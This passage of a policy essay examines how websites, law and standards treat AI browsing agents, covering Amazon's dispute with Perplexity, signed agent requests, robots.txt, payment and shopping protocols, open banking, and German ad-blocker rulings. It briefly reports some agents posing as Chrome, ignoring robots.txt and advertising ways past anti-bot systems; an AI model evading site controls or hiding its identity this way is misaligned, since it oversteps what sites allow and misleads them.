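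Perplexity replies that customers are entitled to help. In a post quoted by CX Dive, the company said Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor". It also compared Amazon to a store that admits only its own personal shoppers, according to Plagiarism Today. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, compare the agent to a browser extension. In their brief, quoted in MediaPost's *Watchdogs To Court*, they accept that Amazon may dislike a customer's choice of extension but deny that it can use the CFAA, the federal anti-hacking statute, to punish that choice. EFF adds that competition would suffer if website owners could police the tools people use to reach their sites.

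Amazon's own products support the worry about competition. Since April 2025, it has offered Buy for Me, a feature that shops on other companies' websites. It also runs Amzn-User, which fetches live web pages when a customer asks a question. Amazon's developer pages say that because a user can initiate these visits, Amzn-User might not follow every instruction in a site's robots.txt, the file in which owners tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. Amzn-User does identify itself, as Amazon demands that Perplexity do, and Amazon publishes the addresses it uses. But Amazon doesn't always accept another site owner's refusal when the request comes from an Amazon customer.

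### What site terms require in late 2026

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) define an agent as "any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for a person or at a person's instruction. An agent must add "Agent/" and its name to the user-agent string in every request. It must answer truthfully if the site asks whether it is human, and it may not imitate human typing or solve the puzzles that sites use to keep software out. Amazon may restrict any agent at its sole discretion, and an agent must stay out once Amazon has asked it to.

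The definition could cover far more than Comet. Voice-control software that clicks a link when a disabled customer says "click" takes at least semi-autonomous action at a person's instruction. An ad blocker that cancels requests by itself might qualify too. Amazon probably had neither in mind, but it has discretion over whatever the definition covers.

Amazon updated its terms on August 14, 2026, but left the section on agents unchanged, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026). The section still appears in ConductAtlas' *Amazon Conditions of Use* (2026), captured a month later. The update sends most new customer disputes to private arbitration. If Amazon penalized a customer for using an agent, the arbitrator's decision wouldn't bind anyone in later cases. PPC Land also notes that Amazon's labeling rule is weak because anyone can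 forge a user-agent string. Cloudflare, which many sites pay to filter their traffic, promotes cryptographic signatures for agents instead.

eBay's terms are stricter on paper. Since February 20, 2026, its user agreement has forbidden "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" and any automated process that tries to place an order without human review, unless eBay has given permission. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* prints the old and new clauses together, and the old one already banned robots and "other automated means". An agent that hands the final payment back to its user would therefore still need eBay's permission. CX Network quotes eBay's explanation that the rules keep interactions "predictable and safe" and let it protect buyers and sellers.

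eBay does admit some agents. Its instructions to bots on the shopping-cart part of the site exclude every automated agent except Google's shopping bot, CX Network reports. EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* presumes that the ban also spares ChatGPT, since eBay worked with OpenAI on a trial of its Operator agent. Safety may explain some of these choices, but a small maker with a careful agent and no partnership would still be outside.

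According to the News/Media Alliance, publishers use terms of service, robots.txt and Cloudflare's bot filters, but they rely heavily on registration walls and paywalls. They do so partly because, as the Alliance concedes, viewing pages open to everyone doesn't by itself violate the CFAA. The Alliance also defends journalists' right to collect information from public websites with software, and agrees that courts should be skeptical of attempts to turn every breach of a site's terms into a crime. A free article paid for by advertising is usually open to everyone, so the publisher has to put it behind a wall before the Alliance's argument about entry applies. The Alliance would let a subscriber use an agent behind the wall only if the publisher and the agent's maker had reached an agreement.

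## The view that agents should carry a bargain between users and websites

An agreement between a publisher and an agent's maker leaves out the subscriber, who has to accept its terms. Nottingham, who wrote RFC 8890, thinks browsers already offer a better model. His April 2026 essay, *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story*, describes the browser as a form of collective bargaining because it represents all its users together in their dealings with websites.

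A single user has little power against a site, and nobody has the patience to negotiate with hundreds of them. Nottingham points to cookie banners, which ask people to settle their privacy site by site until they give up. A browser sets the terms once, for every site. For example, any site may draw a page and run scripts, but none may read a file on the user's disk unless the user picks it. The same terms apply to every user, including people who need a site's service so badly that they would agree to almost anything.

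Nottingham also calls the browser an agent for the websites. Site owners want their pages to appear predictably and need some idea of how people use their sites, while users want accessibility tools and don't want to be tracked. Engineers work out these trade-offs in public, at W3C and the IETF, and users who dislike the result in one browser can pick another.

AI agents have no agreed role of this kind that defines what they may and may not do, so users have little assurance beyond contract and product-liability law that an agent works for them. Sites can't trust agents either. When a browser requests a recipe, the publisher knows roughly what will happen to the page, but an agent might use the recipe to answer one question and discard it, or store it and republish it. Nottingham expects agents to do well inside companies, where contracts govern the relationship, and to meet more resistance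 on the open web.

He thinks running agents in a sealed compartment wouldn't solve this, because every agent could still pester its user into granting intrusive permissions. He would rather have standard tools with limits that people come to take for granted. He admits that those limits are hard to choose while everyone is still finding out what AI is for.

### Who does the bargaining

Users don't elect browser makers to represent them, as workers usually do with the people who bargain for them collectively. Nottingham relies on users' freedom to switch browsers as a check on makers, but that check is weak when one browser, Chrome, dominates the market. The W3C expects makers to stand up for users in standards bodies, but warns them not to treat themselves as users' exclusive representatives.

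W3C now describes EME, the video copy protection that user groups opposed, as an "imperfect" collective bargain. Even open negotiation can produce terms that many users would have refused.

Large companies are also prominent in the negotiations over agents. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the leading method for identifying agents. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which sells bot filtering to websites, and Major works for Google. Anyone may join the IETF's mailing lists, and critics do take part. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) records an objection, raised at one meeting, that such methods would favor organizations that already have ample resources.

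In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) call for shifting power in these negotiations to users by giving them control of their agents. They expect agents run by the dominant platforms to deepen surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. User-controlled agents would require public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, as well as open standards and market regulation. Without such agents, a few companies could own both the agents and the websites and bargain among themselves.

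Balancing the interests of users and websites also seems to conflict with loyalty to the user. Nottingham's browser is partly an agent for websites, whereas W3C's user agent serves only its user. The conflict mostly disappears if people do the balancing when they write the rules, before any purchase. A defense lawyer may not lie to the court, but the client can still count on the lawyer's loyalty because the rule is public and binds the other side's lawyers too. An agent could likewise identify itself, limit how many pages it requests, delete them after the task, and still buy the $9 batteries. But if it picked the $12 pack as a compromise between its user and the shop, it would be disloyal to the user.

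### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth, the method that Meunier and Major describe, relies on a cryptographic signature instead of the easily forged user-agent string:

1. The maker creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed web address.
2. Before each request, the agent uses the private key to sign the name of the site it is contacting, along with an expiry time that should be no more than 24 hours away.
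3. The agent sends the request with the signature and the address of the public key.
4. The site's server fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks that it matches the signature.

If the keys match, the site knows that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. It doesn't learn who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the purchase. A maker with a bad reputation can abandon its address for a new one. IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, the charter of the group developing the standard, covers agents that act for users but leaves out any check on the users themselves.

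Signing suits cloud agents better than local ones because a cloud agent's private key can stay on its maker's servers. If a maker put the same key on every customer's laptop, somebody would soon copy it. A local agent could ask the maker to sign each request, but then the maker would learn which sites the customer visits. A separate key for each customer would let websites track people, a danger Meunier and Major themselves raise.

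Few agents signed their requests at first. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent did. Seven published stable names and network addresses for sites to check, while six presented themselves as Chrome and used home or local connections. Fingerprint's *Web Bot Auth*, a guide from a company that sells bot detection, also lists Browserbase and Manus as signers and reports that Cloudflare, Akamai and Amazon Web Services support the method. Google was experimenting with signatures for its own agent, according to *web-bot-auth*, a blogger's guide.

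The standard is behind schedule. The IETF working group planned to submit it for approval in April 2026, but its first draft dates from September. Crawlbase (2026), a web-scraping company, notes that firms that filter traffic for websites were checking signatures before the group adopted the proposal.

*FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognize browsing agents, concludes that voluntary schemes are ineffective because some agents don't identify themselves. That goes a little far, since a site could still treat signed agents better than unidentified ones. But makers need a reward like that to identify their agents, because identification can hurt their users. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), a November study of sites that serve agents different content, calls voluntary declaration a liability until agents can prove what they are. Nottingham mentions sites that don't want bots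 to see their prices, and a shop that recognized the agent could leave the $9 pack out of its results.

### Preferences in robots.txt

A robots.txt file can't keep anyone out. Under RFC 9309, the IETF's 2022 robots.txt standard, its rules are not a form of access authorization. Needham and Craig (2025), in *Web Bot Authentication Use Cases*, told an IETF meeting that bots made about 23% of requests to the BBC's website despite the restrictions in its robots.txt. The BBC was serving bots 10 million to 100 million pages a day.

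Agent makers disagree about whether robots.txt applies when a user asks for a page. OpenAI has told site owners that it may not apply when ChatGPT fetches a page for a user. Google and Perplexity generally ignore it for such requests, and Amazon sometimes does with Amzn-User, while Anthropic has promised to obey it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no clear statement for 16 of its 30 agents about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs, or how the agent gets access to pages. BrowserUse advertised that its agent could browse "like a human" and get past anti-bot systems.

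The case for ignoring robots.txt is that its inventors meant it for crawlers. Browsers have never consulted it, and an agent that opens one page for one person does much the same job as a browser. But an agent can also open forty pages to answer one question and condense them into a paragraph, in which case forty publishers each serve a page and may get no reader. A test based only on whether a user made the request is too crude, because it treats both cases the same. A limit on the number of pages per task would address the publishers' complaint more directly, and would still let people use agents for tasks like buying batteries.

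*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready online shops are for agents, cites network data showing that crawling triggered by users grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. It also reports that one large network now blocks agents by default on pages with advertisements when a new website joins. This default is a kind of collective bargain, but the network made it only on behalf of websites.

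### Payment per visit

Cloudflare lets publishers charge for automated visits. According to Crawlbase, Cloudflare opened a trial of this system, called pay per crawl, on July 1, 2025, the same day it began blocking AI crawlers by default. The publisher sets a price per request. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare's server returns the code 402 ("payment required") and the price instead of the page. The crawler can repeat the request with an agreement to pay, or it can include the most it will pay in the first request. Cloudflare then delivers the page, bills the crawler's operator and passes the money to the publisher. Cloudflare needs the crawler's signature to know whom to bill.

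Cloudflare built the scheme for crawlers but has suggested that people might give an agent a budget to spend on pages. That would suit a news site better than a battery shop, which has little reason to charge customers to look at its products. It would also create a new conflict of interest if the agent's maker paid for pages out of a flat subscription. The maker would save money whenever the agent chose a free article over a better one that cost two cents, and the user would probably never notice. A loyal agent would at least have to tell its user that it had passed over the better source because of the price.

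*terms.txt* (2026) proposes a protocol for both consent and payment, so that an agent could learn a site's terms before using the site. Such proposals can make the terms clear, but agents and websites still have to accept them.

### Shopping protocols

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. It lets an agent order goods without clicking through a shop's pages. The shop supplies a list of products, prices and stock levels. When the user chooses a product in ChatGPT, OpenAI's server sends the order to the shop, which returns the total including tax and delivery. After the user confirms, the payment company issues a code that works only at that shop and only up to the agreed amount. The shop can accept or decline the order, and it handles delivery and returns as usual.

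In January 2026 Google announced the Universal Commerce Protocol, the standard it developed with Shopify and several online shops. A shop publishes a file describing what it supports, such as discounts or particular payment methods, and an agent reads the file to learn how to place an order. In Google's companion protocol for payments, the user signs a record of what the agent may buy. This record could settle part of Amazon's complaint about the user who types "order paper towels", because it would show whether the user had approved the purchase.

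These protocols give shops much of what Amazon says it wants. The agent identifies itself, the shop knows that software placed the order, and the payment code limits the damage if something goes wrong. The user has less protection. The shop decides which products and prices to list, and the user may not know what it left out. *Get In, Decide, Prove* cites controlled experiments in which the interface a shop offered changed the outcome of agents' purchases.

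A published protocol also doesn't require a shop to accept every agent, or an agent's maker to include every shop. A maker that earns a fee on each sale has a reason to favor participating shops. Paid whitelisting was an earlier private bargain of this kind, between ad blocker makers and advertisers. Nottingham's bargain would give every user the same terms, whereas under these protocols the terms can depend on which companies have made a deal.

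### How identification makes exclusion easier

In 2023, engineers at Google proposed a system called Web Environment Integrity. It would have let a website request proof that a visitor's browser was running on a genuine device with unmodified software. The browser would get a signed answer from an outside checker, such as Google's own service on Android phones, and send it to the site. The engineers wanted to help sites detect fake advertising views, fake accounts and cheating in games. They said they didn't want to interfere with browser extensions.

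Mozilla, Brave and Vivaldi opposed the plan because they feared that websites would refuse any browser or operating system the checker didn't approve. A small browser maker would then need the approval of a company it competed with, and a site might eventually require a browser that couldn't block ads. The engineers had foreseen some of these problems and considered having the checker return no result on a small share of visits, so that websites that turned away everyone without a result would lose genuine customers. Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and announced a narrower version for media embedded in Android apps.

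Web Bot Auth is less intrusive because it identifies agents whose makers choose to take part and doesn't inspect the user's device. Meunier and Major state that a missing signature is no evidence that a visitor is automated or evasive, and that their draft gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. But they leave that decision to the site. Once most well-known agents sign, a shop will lose little by refusing everything else that looks like software. Nottingham records the worry that every bot might then have to authenticate, which would make new bots harder to introduce. Others at the IETF think sites are entitled to more control, given how much bot traffic they now receive.

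Many of the reasons websites have for identifying agents don't require knowing their names. For example, a site that only wants to stop excessive requests can limit whoever makes them. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes that an organization called an anchor check each agent against a published policy, for instance by confirming that a registered company runs it, and issue a credential. The agent then gives the website a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential from that anchor, without revealing which agent it is. The site can limit each agent's requests, but it can't use the credential to block a particular competitor's product.

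Because agents are anonymous under this design, a site can't audit a particular agent or keep a list of banned ones, and attacks such as trying out stolen passwords become harder to spot. The site might still recognize an agent by its network address or behavior, which would undo the anonymity. The design is also an early draft that has had little security analysis. Even if it works, Amazon could refuse every agent that presents a credential, because a technical standard can't force a shop to admit agents.

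### Open banking in Europe

European law does impose such an obligation on banks. The conflict that led to it resembles Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. Sofort, a German payment company, let shoppers pay by bank transfer. It logged in to their accounts with their credentials and ordered the transfers. The banks' standard terms forbade customers from entering their PINs on such services. In 2016 Germany's competition authority found that these terms broke competition law. The banks had cited security, but the authority concluded that the terms also hampered competitors.

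The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which has applied since January 2018, replaced that fight with a right of access for services that read a customer's account information or start payments. Companies that start payments need a license, those that only read accounts need to register, and both need insurance or a similar guarantee. Under detailed rules that followed in 2019, the service identifies itself to the bank with a digital certificate from a supervised issuer.

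If the customer has consented, the bank must give the service access and can't require a contract first. It must treat a payment order sent through the service like one sent directly by the customer, unless it has an objective reason not to. The bank may refuse access if it has evidence of fraud or unauthorized use, but it must report the refusal to the regulator. These rules answer Perplexity's fear about labels, because learning a service's name doesn't let a bank exclude it at will.

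The service has duties too. It may not change the amount or recipient of a payment, and it may use the customer's data only to do what the customer requested. The bank refunds the customer for an unauthorized payment, then recovers the money from the service if the service was responsible. The customer doesn't have to work out which company made the mistake. Google, by contrast, makes its agent's users responsible for unexpected purchases.

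The right has been hard to enforce. Payment companies complained that banks built poor interfaces and added needless steps, and in 2020 the European Banking Authority had to specify which obstacles were unlawful. EU lawmakers reached a political agreement on a replacement for the directive in November 2025. A shop legally required to admit agents could obstruct them in similar ways, with slow pages or repeated requests for confirmation.

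### The unfinished rule in the United States

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, requires financial institutions to give consumers certain data about their accounts on request, as the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* explains. The Act defines a consumer to include an agent, trustee or representative acting for a person. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule to implement this requirement. Banks would have to build interfaces, generally free of charge, for companies that their customers had authorized. Those companies would have to make disclosures and accept limits on how they handled the data.

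The American right is narrower than the European one. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) points out that section 1033 covers access to data, not payments, although the CFPB's rule would also make banks share the details a company needs to start a payment. Banks would still have no general duty under section 1033 to carry out payment orders from a customer's software.

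The first banks were supposed to comply with the rule by April 1, 2026, but a federal court has barred the CFPB from enforcing it while the bureau reconsiders it, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) reports that by early August the CFPB had sent a new proposal to the White House for review, but its text was not yet public. The bureau had asked for views on whether banks may charge for access and on who may act as a consumer's representative. Meanwhile, large banks have been arranging access through private partnerships, according to American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026).

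FDATA, a trade group for financial technology companies, argues that no open banking system lets banks charge for access that a customer has authorized. It says banks recover the cost through account fees and lending. The Consumer Bankers Association wants the ban on fees lifted so that banks can charge the companies that use their systems.

The bankers' argument about representatives bears more directly on browsing agents. The association contends that data companies don't count as representatives, because their relationship with the consumer is a business one, often based on making money from the consumer's data, rather than a fiduciary one. Banks would benefit if regulators agreed, but the argument also suggests that a right of entry could depend on a legal duty of loyalty. An agent's maker that accepted such a duty would have a better claim to enter as the customer's representative than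 one that sold its users' data or took money from sellers.

### What a rule for browsing agents would need

A rule modeled on European open banking would have to require agents to identify themselves and sites to admit them. If it only required sites to admit agents, shops would have to accept software without knowing who was responsible for it. The rule would also need a short list of reasons for refusing an agent, such as fraud or excessive traffic, and a regulator that could review refusals quickly, because an agent's maker could lose its users to a competitor while waiting two years for a court.

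Someone would have to decide which agents qualify. A large maker could afford a European-style license, but a hobbyist couldn't. Senator Warner's draft bill would require only registration, but hobbyists would have to register too. A lighter rule could exempt personal agents that make no more requests than a person might. Makers that serve millions of people could accept stricter duties, including carrying insurance and compensating users and shops for the agent's mistakes.

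The right to enter would also do little for users if the shop could show their agents worse offers. One remedy, based on the European rule on equal treatment of payment orders, would be to require shops to show an agent the same products and prices that its user would see. Regulators could test this by comparing what an agent receives with what an ordinary browser receives. In return, the agent's maker could use the pages only for the user's task, not to train a model or build a rival catalogue.

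Banks are an easier case than websites in two respects. Europe has a few thousand banks, all supervised, whereas the web has many millions of sites, and the owner of a small recipe site can't build and maintain a special interface. Warner's draft avoids this problem by covering only very large platforms. Banks also lose little advertising revenue when a customer checks a balance through another company's app. A shop that sells sponsored listings loses revenue when agents ignore them, so it would press for an access fee to make up for it. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the fee may cover only the cost of serving the agent or also the lost advertising revenue. For a free news site, the dispute would be mostly about the fee, since the publisher already lets everyone in and wants to be paid for access.

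## What German courts decided about ad blockers

German media companies have sued for more than two decades to protect their advertising revenue from software and devices that remove ads. Most of these cases were against Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus. The media companies relied first on unfair competition law, then on antitrust law, and most recently on copyright. Several cases reached the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), Germany's highest court for civil disputes. It decides legal questions using the facts that lower courts have established. If it finds a legal error and the facts are incomplete, it sends the case back, so some of these disputes have produced an important ruling without a known final outcome.

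### The television fairy

In the late 1990s a company began selling a television attachment called the Fernsehfee, or "television fairy". It switched the set to a channel without advertisements whenever a commercial break began (Griese 1999, *Courts Allow*). A private broadcaster asked for an injunction because it feared falling advertising revenue would put it out of business. The Frankfurt appeal court refused the injunction in September 1999.

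RTL, one of Germany's largest private broadcasters, took its own case to the Bundesgerichtshof and largely lost on June 24, 2004. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, the court reasoned that viewers decided whether to switch off the advertising and that the ad-blocking device left RTL free to choose its own programs. The court also reasoned that the device made RTL's business harder but didn't seriously threaten the company's existence.

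RTL did not pursue the matter further because the original devices had already left the market, although the Observatory reports that RTL still wanted a ban on similar products. The ruling left publishers one possible argument, which they could make against ad blockers: that a more popular device might threaten a media company's existence.

### Why offering Adblock Plus was not unfair competition

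Courts in Hamburg and Munich dismissed the first claims against Eyeo in spring 2015. The rule against targeted obstruction in Germany's Unfair Competition Act protects companies only from their competitors. Ghalamkarizadeh (2015) reports in *Part II of the AdBlock Plus trilogy* that the Munich judges thought Eyeo's business was too different from that of the broadcasters RTL and ProSiebenSat.1 to make them competitors. Eyeo gave software to internet users and didn't make programs or publish news.

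The Cologne appeal court took a different view in Axel Springer's case in 2016. It held that a company enters another's market by interfering with its sales or advertising, even if the two sell different things. The Bundesgerichtshof also treated publishers and Eyeo as competitors, but that finding only gave publishers the right to sue.

Axel Springer lost on April 19, 2018, in case I ZR 154/16. Universität Potsdam's *Schwerpunktklausur SPB III* (2020), the model answer to a law exam, reprints much of the judgment. The court first treated free blocking and paid whitelisting as one business, because Eyeo could sell exceptions only if its software was already blocking advertisements. The fact that users paid nothing therefore did not exempt Eyeo from the Act.

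Conduct that harms a competitor is unlawful under this rule only if it mainly aims to push the competitor out of the market, or if it leaves the competitor unable to sell its product on reasonable terms through its own efforts. Axel Springer argued that ad blocking could only be meant to weaken publishers. The court replied that Adblock Plus depended on publishers' websites continuing to work. Whitelisting also let publishers earn some advertising revenue, and the fees that publishers resented most helped show that Eyeo was pursuing its own profit rather than trying to destroy them.

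The court then considered whether Eyeo had interfered directly with Axel Springer's product by destroying, removing, altering or damaging it. Eyeo hadn't done so, because users decided for themselves whether to install and run the software. Axel Springer objected that Eyeo alone chose which advertisements went on its lists, and that 99% of users never changed the default settings. The court said that even if that was true, Eyeo had only supplied a product, and its use was up to the user.

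This is a fairly limited idea of choice. Someone who installs Adblock Plus has decided to block advertisements, but hasn't decided to let a particular company's advertisements through. The court didn't have to distinguish between these decisions when it ruled on whether Eyeo had interfered directly with Axel Springer's pages, because that complaint was about advertisements Eyeo blocked.

### How the court weighed readers against publishers

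A company can also obstruct a competitor indirectly, by giving other people the means to do it, so users' choice to block ads didn't settle the whole case. In the judgment reprinted by Universität Potsdam, the court weighed the interests of everyone involved to decide whether the obstruction was unfair. Axel Springer could rely on the freedom of the press, which in Germany covers a newspaper's advertisements as well as its articles. Both companies could rely on the freedom to pursue an occupation, and a ban on Eyeo's main product would have severely restricted Eyeo's.

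German courts recognize a basic right to be left alone by advertising that is forced on people, such as unwanted mail. The court didn't think that advertisements on a free news site were forced on anyone, because readers could stay away. It still gave weight to readers' wish to avoid intrusive advertising, even if the constitution might not protect that wish.

The court concluded that a reader who chooses to visit a site funded by advertising can't demand that the publisher leave out intrusive advertisements. It also found that the publisher has no right to make the reader look at them or do without an ad blocker, at least if the publisher takes no technical measures against ad blockers.

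The court said that media companies have to face competition and innovation like other businesses, which includes developing countermeasures against ad blockers. Axel Springer could already lock out visitors who used ad blockers, and it could also charge for its articles. The court therefore rejected the argument that Eyeo was forcing the publisher to pay for whitelisting.

Axel Springer also argued that ad blockers were destroying free, advertising-funded content. German law can prohibit conduct that seriously threatens competition across a market, even if it isn't aimed at any one company. But the Cologne court had found no sign that ad blockers had made it impossible for publishers to offer free content with advertising, and the Bundesgerichtshof accepted this. It added that unfair competition law isn't there to preserve existing business models.

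I find the reasoning persuasive for a market in which publishers have workable alternatives, but it depends on evidence that could change. A small local newspaper might lose most of its readers if it locked out everyone with an ad blocker, and too few people might subscribe. The court didn't address what would follow if many publishers could prove they were in this position.

After the decision, Axel Springer announced a constitutional complaint. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Federal Constitutional Court had by late 2019 dismissed a large German online newspaper's complaint against an earlier Bundesgerichtshof ruling. The Observatory doesn't name the newspaper.

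### Why the judges disagreed about paid whitelisting

On June 24, 2016, the Cologne appeal court ruled partly in Axel Springer's favor. It accepted that Eyeo could offer an ad blocker but found that charging for whitelisting was an aggressive commercial practice. CMS (2018), the law firm that represented Eyeo, says no other German court had considered this practice unlawful. The Hamburg appeal court decided a case in Eyeo's favor a month before the Bundesgerichtshof ruled.

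The law on aggressive practices protects consumers and businesses from undue pressure. A company breaks it by using a position of power in a way that substantially limits someone's ability to make an informed decision. The Cologne court identified the businesses under pressure as companies that wanted to advertise on Axel Springer's sites. They had contracted with the publisher to show their advertisements, but Eyeo's software blocked them. Only Eyeo could unblock the advertisements, and it wanted a share of the revenue for doing so.

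The Bundesgerichtshof agreed with the Cologne court that Eyeo had power over these advertisers. The Universität Potsdam text shows that Eyeo itself had said its software ran on more than 9.5 million devices, and that Google, Amazon and Yahoo had signed contracts with the company. Eyeo objected that users controlled the software and could choose to block every advertisement. The court rejected this argument because Eyeo supplied the software with its whitelist on by default.

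But the Bundesgerichtshof disagreed with the Cologne court about how Eyeo had used that power. The Cologne court had relied partly on a provision about obstacles that prevent people from exercising their contractual rights. The Bundesgerichtshof held that the provision covers only rights against the company applying the pressure. It would apply, for example, if a telephone company made it needlessly difficult for customers to cancel their contracts. Eyeo was interfering with contracts between advertisers and Axel Springer, to which it wasn't a party.

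The court also found that the fee for whitelisting didn't stop advertisers from thinking clearly about whether to pay. The law protects businesses as well as consumers, but judges assume that a business has ordinary commercial experience. A company that learns about ad blockers can compare the price of whitelisting with its other options.

That answers the legal question, because the law on aggressive practices deals with impaired decisions. But an advertiser can understand an offer and still have no good alternative to it. Whether Eyeo had too much power over its prices was a matter for antitrust law.

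### The antitrust cases of 2019

Companies from the RTL and ProSiebenSat.1 groups lost in the Munich appeal court on August 17, 2017. The Bundesgerichtshof overturned much of the RTL judgment on October 8, 2019 (KZR 73/17), and much of the ProSiebenSat.1 judgment on December 10 (KZR 57/19).

German antitrust law prohibits a company that dominates a market from unfairly obstructing other businesses or discriminating between them without good reason. The result therefore depends heavily on how a court defines the market. The Munich judges had defined it as access to all internet users in Germany. At most, slightly more than 20% of them used Adblock Plus, which was too few to make Eyeo dominant.

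The Munich court compared Eyeo to a discount grocery chain. A food manufacturer can't reach the chain's regular customers if the chain refuses to stock its products, but that doesn't mean a small chain dominates the food market. The Bundesgerichtshof rejected the comparison in *Werbeblocker III* (2019), its decision in RTL's case. It reasoned that a grocery chain brings a manufacturer customers, whereas publishers could already reach their readers before Eyeo's software created an obstacle, and Eyeo was selling only the removal of that obstacle.

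The court therefore examined a much smaller market, the one for access to people who had installed Adblock Plus. Eyeo would dominate that market if publishers had no other economically sensible way to show those people advertisements. In that case, a publisher would rationally pay almost any fee that left it some of the revenue from the unblocked advertisements.

In 2019 the court did not count a paywall as an alternative to whitelisting. It had told Axel Springer in 2018 that the company could protect itself by charging readers, but the 2019 case raised a different question. A publisher that switches to subscriptions gives up the advertising business for which it needed whitelisting, so the option doesn't limit what Eyeo can charge publishers that remain funded by advertising. The court also doubted that many sites could find enough people willing to pay.

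Other countermeasures might also be relevant. Some companies sold software that they claimed could bypass Adblock Plus, and RTL could show some of its video advertisements despite the blocker. Sites could also lock out Adblock Plus users or give them a worse service, for example by showing films only in a small window. But the Munich court hadn't established how well these methods worked or what they cost. The Bundesgerichtshof thought it likely that a lock-out would persuade only some people to turn off their ad blockers, and perhaps only temporarily.

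The October decision left open whether Eyeo was dominant. In December, in *Wettbewerbsbeschränkung durch Werbeblocker im Internet* (2019), the Bundesgerichtshof applied a legal presumption that Eyeo was dominant in the market it had opened. Eyeo would have to explain in detail why publishers' alternatives kept it from being dominant. ProSiebenSat.1 would still have to prove that Eyeo had abused its position, because being dominant isn't unlawful.

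### Default settings and Eyeo's own interest

Both judgments record that more than 90% of Adblock Plus users kept the default settings, which blocked all advertising that wasn't on Eyeo's whitelist. In 2018 the court said that even if 99% of users kept the defaults, Eyeo wouldn't be responsible for a choice users made. The defaults mattered more under antitrust law. If users commonly edited their own lists, a publisher could ask its readers for an exception and avoid paying Eyeo. Because few users did, publishers usually had to deal with the company.

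The Munich court had found that users with the necessary computer skills could unblock a site themselves. The Bundesgerichtshof told the court to consider whether the option was clear and easy enough to use. If the button were prominent, a publisher might be able to persuade a loyal reader to allow its advertisements permanently. If Eyeo had made the option needlessly hard to use, the default settings would have protected Eyeo's fees more than its users' wishes.

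Readers are generally free to suppress advertising, so Eyeo may help them do it, although the judges were not especially sympathetic to readers who wanted free articles without the advertising that paid for them. The Bundesgerichtshof held that Eyeo's own interest in controlling publishers' advertising and taking a share of the revenue deserves no protection in itself. It counts only if pursuing it serves users' legitimate interests or pays for developing and maintaining the software, with a reasonable profit.

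This reasoning comes close to the view that software should serve its user first, though the court was applying antitrust law, and only to a company that might be dominant. Eyeo could cite its users' wishes to justify interfering with publishers' business, but not to justify restrictions that mainly earned Eyeo money.

Eyeo said it wanted to protect people from annoying advertisements while letting free sites earn money from acceptable ones. The Bundesgerichtshof told the Munich court to examine many points, including whether Eyeo's criteria for acceptable advertising plausibly protected users and whether the company applied them consistently. Eyeo allowed only static text and images, which was a serious restriction for broadcasters that earned most of their income from video advertising. In the December case, the Bundesgerichtshof added that it might be unfair if the criteria suited the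 largest online advertising companies but were hard for media companies to meet.

The Munich court also had to consider whether Eyeo could justify charging only large sites, and whether it could justify its usual fee of 30% of the advertising revenue. The court accepted that publishers might get more for the fee than having their ads unblocked, because ads that had passed a credible test might attract more attention or sell for a higher price.

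Some of the broadcasters' other arguments failed outright. RTL claimed that Eyeo had misled users by presenting itself as a community project with no interest in profit. The Munich judges disagreed because Eyeo's website explained how it made money and said that some larger companies paid it. The Bundesgerichtshof found no error in their reasoning. It also rejected ProSiebenSat.1's claim that the whitelisting agreements themselves restricted competition, because the agreements allowed more advertising to appear, and only for Adblock Plus users.

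The Munich court doesn't appear to have published a judgment in either case since then. Whether Eyeo dominated the market and charged unfair fees is therefore still undecided, at least publicly, seven years after the cases returned there.

### Bild's lock-out and the fight over evading it

In October 2015, Axel Springer's newspaper Bild began locking out visitors who used ad blockers, a remedy the Bundesgerichtshof later recommended. They could turn off the ad blocker or pay for a subscription with less advertising. Instructions for getting past the lock-out soon appeared online, and Axel Springer took legal action against people who spread them.

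Slides from a talk to the Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's computer science society, mention a dispute with a YouTuber, criminal complaints and section 95a of the Copyright Act. Section 95a bans circumventing effective technical measures that protect copyrighted works, or supplying tools to do so. Axel Springer also obtained a preliminary injunction against Eyeo from the Hamburg regional court over filter rules that defeated Bild's lock-out. A preliminary injunction carries less weight than a final judgment because the court grants it quickly after a limited examination.

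Section 95a fits a lock-out somewhat awkwardly because it usually targets tools that break copy protection on films or games. Bild's lock-out also controlled access to copyrighted articles, but its purpose was to make readers accept advertisements or pay. An ad blocker can sometimes defeat such a lock-out with a single extra rule, which raises the question of whether it was "effective". But effectiveness cannot require a measure to be unbreakable, or the section would protect only measures that nobody could evade.

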